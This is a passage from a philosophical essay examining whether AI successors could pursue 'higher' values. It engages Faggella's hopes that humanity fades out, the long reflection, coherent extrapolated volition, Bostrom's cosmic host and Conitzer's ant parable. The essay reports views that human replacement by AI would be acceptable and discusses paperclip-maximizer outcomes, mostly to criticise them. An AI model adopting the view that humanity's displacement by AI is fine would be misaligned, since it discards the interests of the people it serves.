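This inference uses a ranking that humans drew up. When we say that people enjoy higher goods than crabs, we are counting jokes and science as goods. A ranking by crab standards would presumably start with food and mates, and human civilisation might not come out on top. The horseshoe crab is also a distant cousin of ours, not an earlier stage of us, so comparing it with a human doesn't show what happens to minds over time.

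Faggella also mentions creatures that really were our ancestors, such as fish that came onto land, but our own ancestry is misleading too. Suppose 1,024 lineages each go through ten changes, and every change is equally likely to make a lineage better or worse by human standards. On average, one lineage will improve all ten times, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If that lineage produces philosophers, they will look back on ten improvements and expect more, even though the next change is as likely to make things worse as better.

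Greater capability may well tend to bring new goods, since evolution isn't a series of coin tosses. Better evidence would come from lineages that became clever separately from ours. The octopuses that played with the cap of a test tube are a small piece of that evidence, since most people would count play as a good. But every mind in the pattern so far has belonged to an animal, and probably one that could feel. A machine might be the first very capable mind that feels nothing, so we can't use the pattern to predict what it would be like.

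Another of Faggella's arguments makes the forecast even less certain. He told the Future of Life Institute that it would be unreasonable to expect any one value, such as keeping humans happy, to survive while a successor's whole way of valuing things kept changing. He therefore expects humanity to fade out, and hopes it will do so blissfully. By the same reasoning, the successor's interest in consciousness or discovery might not survive either. He thinks the drive to persist will last through all the changes and that new capacities will keep emerging from it, but a paperclip maximizer would have that drive too.

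So even if we extend the pattern, humans still decide what counts as higher. The successor could still have pleasures that humans don't, because "more capable minds enjoy more" can be true of pleasures we will never have. But the further the successor develops beyond us, the less reason we have to think that what it does is still "higher" in our sense.

### Trusting a process

Another way out is to judge only how values change, not where they end up. Similarly, people who trust a fair trial agree to accept the verdict before they know it. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord recommends a version of this for the whole species, which he calls the long reflection. Once humanity is safe from extinction, it would spend as long as necessary working out what kind of future is best before doing anything irreversible.

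Some of Faggella's friendlier readers want this sort of inquiry to include AIs. They would ask how widely power should be spread, how curious the whole system should be, and how it would find out that it was wrong. They think it is a mistake to ask whether humans or machines should be in charge.

Science is the best precedent for trusting a method without knowing where it will lead. Isaac Newton would have found quantum mechanics bizarre, but physicists arrived at it through experiment and calculation, which he also used and could have had good reason to trust. People today could likewise trust a process of moral inquiry to reach conclusions that would make no sense to them now. But a wrong theory of the atom eventually makes false predictions, and nobody has found an equally reliable test for a wrong theory of value.

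Someone also has to decide which changes count as learning and which as corruption. Brainwashing is an easy case, but an AI so eloquent that nobody who talks to it ever disagrees with it again is a harder one. The designers of the process must also choose who takes part and when it ends, and the first designers will be human.

Suppose a long reflection goes well. Everyone can speak, nobody lies, and after ten thousand years the participants agree to turn the universe into paperclips. Anyone who accepts that outcome judges only the process. I suspect most people would conclude that something must have gone wrong along the way, which would mean they judge a process partly by its results. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* describes a similar choice about ethical principles that seem to require humanity to count for far less than it does now. Readers can accept that conclusion, or they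 can reject the principles because they find it too absurd.

One could also judge a process by how long it can continue. The title of Faggella's interview with the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach, The Trajectory's *Building an AGI to Play the Longest Games*, suggests a standard of this kind. Used alone, this standard rules out minds that destroy themselves but places no limit on what the others pursue. A paperclip maximizer that planned a trillion years ahead would do very well by it.

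Two equally fair reflections might also reach different answers. Forethought's essay series *Better Futures* argues against expecting people to converge on the good, even if advanced AI helps them reflect. If they don't converge, reflection won't have identified a single higher good, and people will have to choose among its results some other way.

### Asking a wiser mind

Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, has a similar aim but starts from what people want. In his simplest example, someone asks for box A because they think it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knew this would hand over box B. Yudkowsky wanted a powerful AI to do the same for all of humanity. It would work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and act where those wishes agreed.

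He allowed that people might not recognise the result. He used the word "distance" for how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person who has it. At a short distance, the person would agree as soon as they heard the explanation. At a medium distance, they would need a long education first. At a long distance, they couldn't understand the wish.

This is the most promising answer to the dilemma. A good reached through a long series of corrections would be beyond any living human's understanding, but it would still differ from paperclips because the corrections would connect it to things people care about now. Nobody alive could check the later corrections, however, so people would have to trust the AI to have worked them out correctly.

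People would also have to decide whose wishes to extrapolate. One later proposal would start from the interests of all sentient beings, including animals and digital minds, because an AI that served only human wishes might let the others suffer on a vast scale. And people would have to decide which changes to a person are improvements. Knowing more is fairly uncontroversial, but being "more the people we wished we were" depends on what people wish to be like. In November 2026 Teslo complained that even optimistic visions of life with superintelligence leave little room for human self-determination. The same complaint applies here, because an AI that has already worked out what we would decide may leave us very few choices of our own.

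It also matters that the wishes are ours. At Faggella's symposium, a researcher from a major AI company told Vox that it would be all right if humans didn't survive, because AIs had learned from human writing and so the human spirit would live on. But AIs can know human values without holding them, and in that case their approval is evidence only of their own values.

Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, considers deferring to minds that have no connection with us. He suggests there may be a "cosmic host" whose preferences or agreements amount to norms for everyone, and that insisting on our own norms at all costs may be unwise. *What can we say about the cosmic host* (2026) sets out what would have to be true for this to matter, including that a superintelligence could discover what the host prefers. Such norms would come from outside humanity, but we could obey them out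 of prudence without learning that they are good, as a traveller might obey a foreign law only to stay out of prison. If we obeyed the host because it was fair or neighbourly to do so, we would be following a standard we already hold.

Conitzer's last memoir shows how badly extrapolation can go. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. After much controversy, it decides that they would probably like some ants to travel at close to the speed of light, so those ants could watch other colonies develop rapidly. Conitzer doubts that the question has an answer, because ants that could understand it would no longer be the ants we know. If the Council maximised the ants' pleasure instead, it would be following its own view of what is good for them.

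Humans may be better placed than ants, since we can already argue about our values and wish for better ones. Conitzer finds it fairly plausible that language and culture will let human understanding keep growing, though he doubts it will ever reach everything. He notes that, after a century, physicists still have little intuitive grasp of quantum mechanics.

In the Asimov Press short story *The Gentle Romance*, an AI assures a man that his future self will still be recognisable to him. He replies that it won't be recognisable in any way that people want today. Both could be right, because people can change in ways they once dreaded and not regret it.

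Something that starts with humans therefore needn't be limited by them. People probably count in tens because they have ten fingers, but the numbers don't stop at ten. The starting point may matter more for values than for numbers, though. Someone who started by counting in twelves would have found the same primes, but a mind that started by wanting paperclips might never find anything humans would value.
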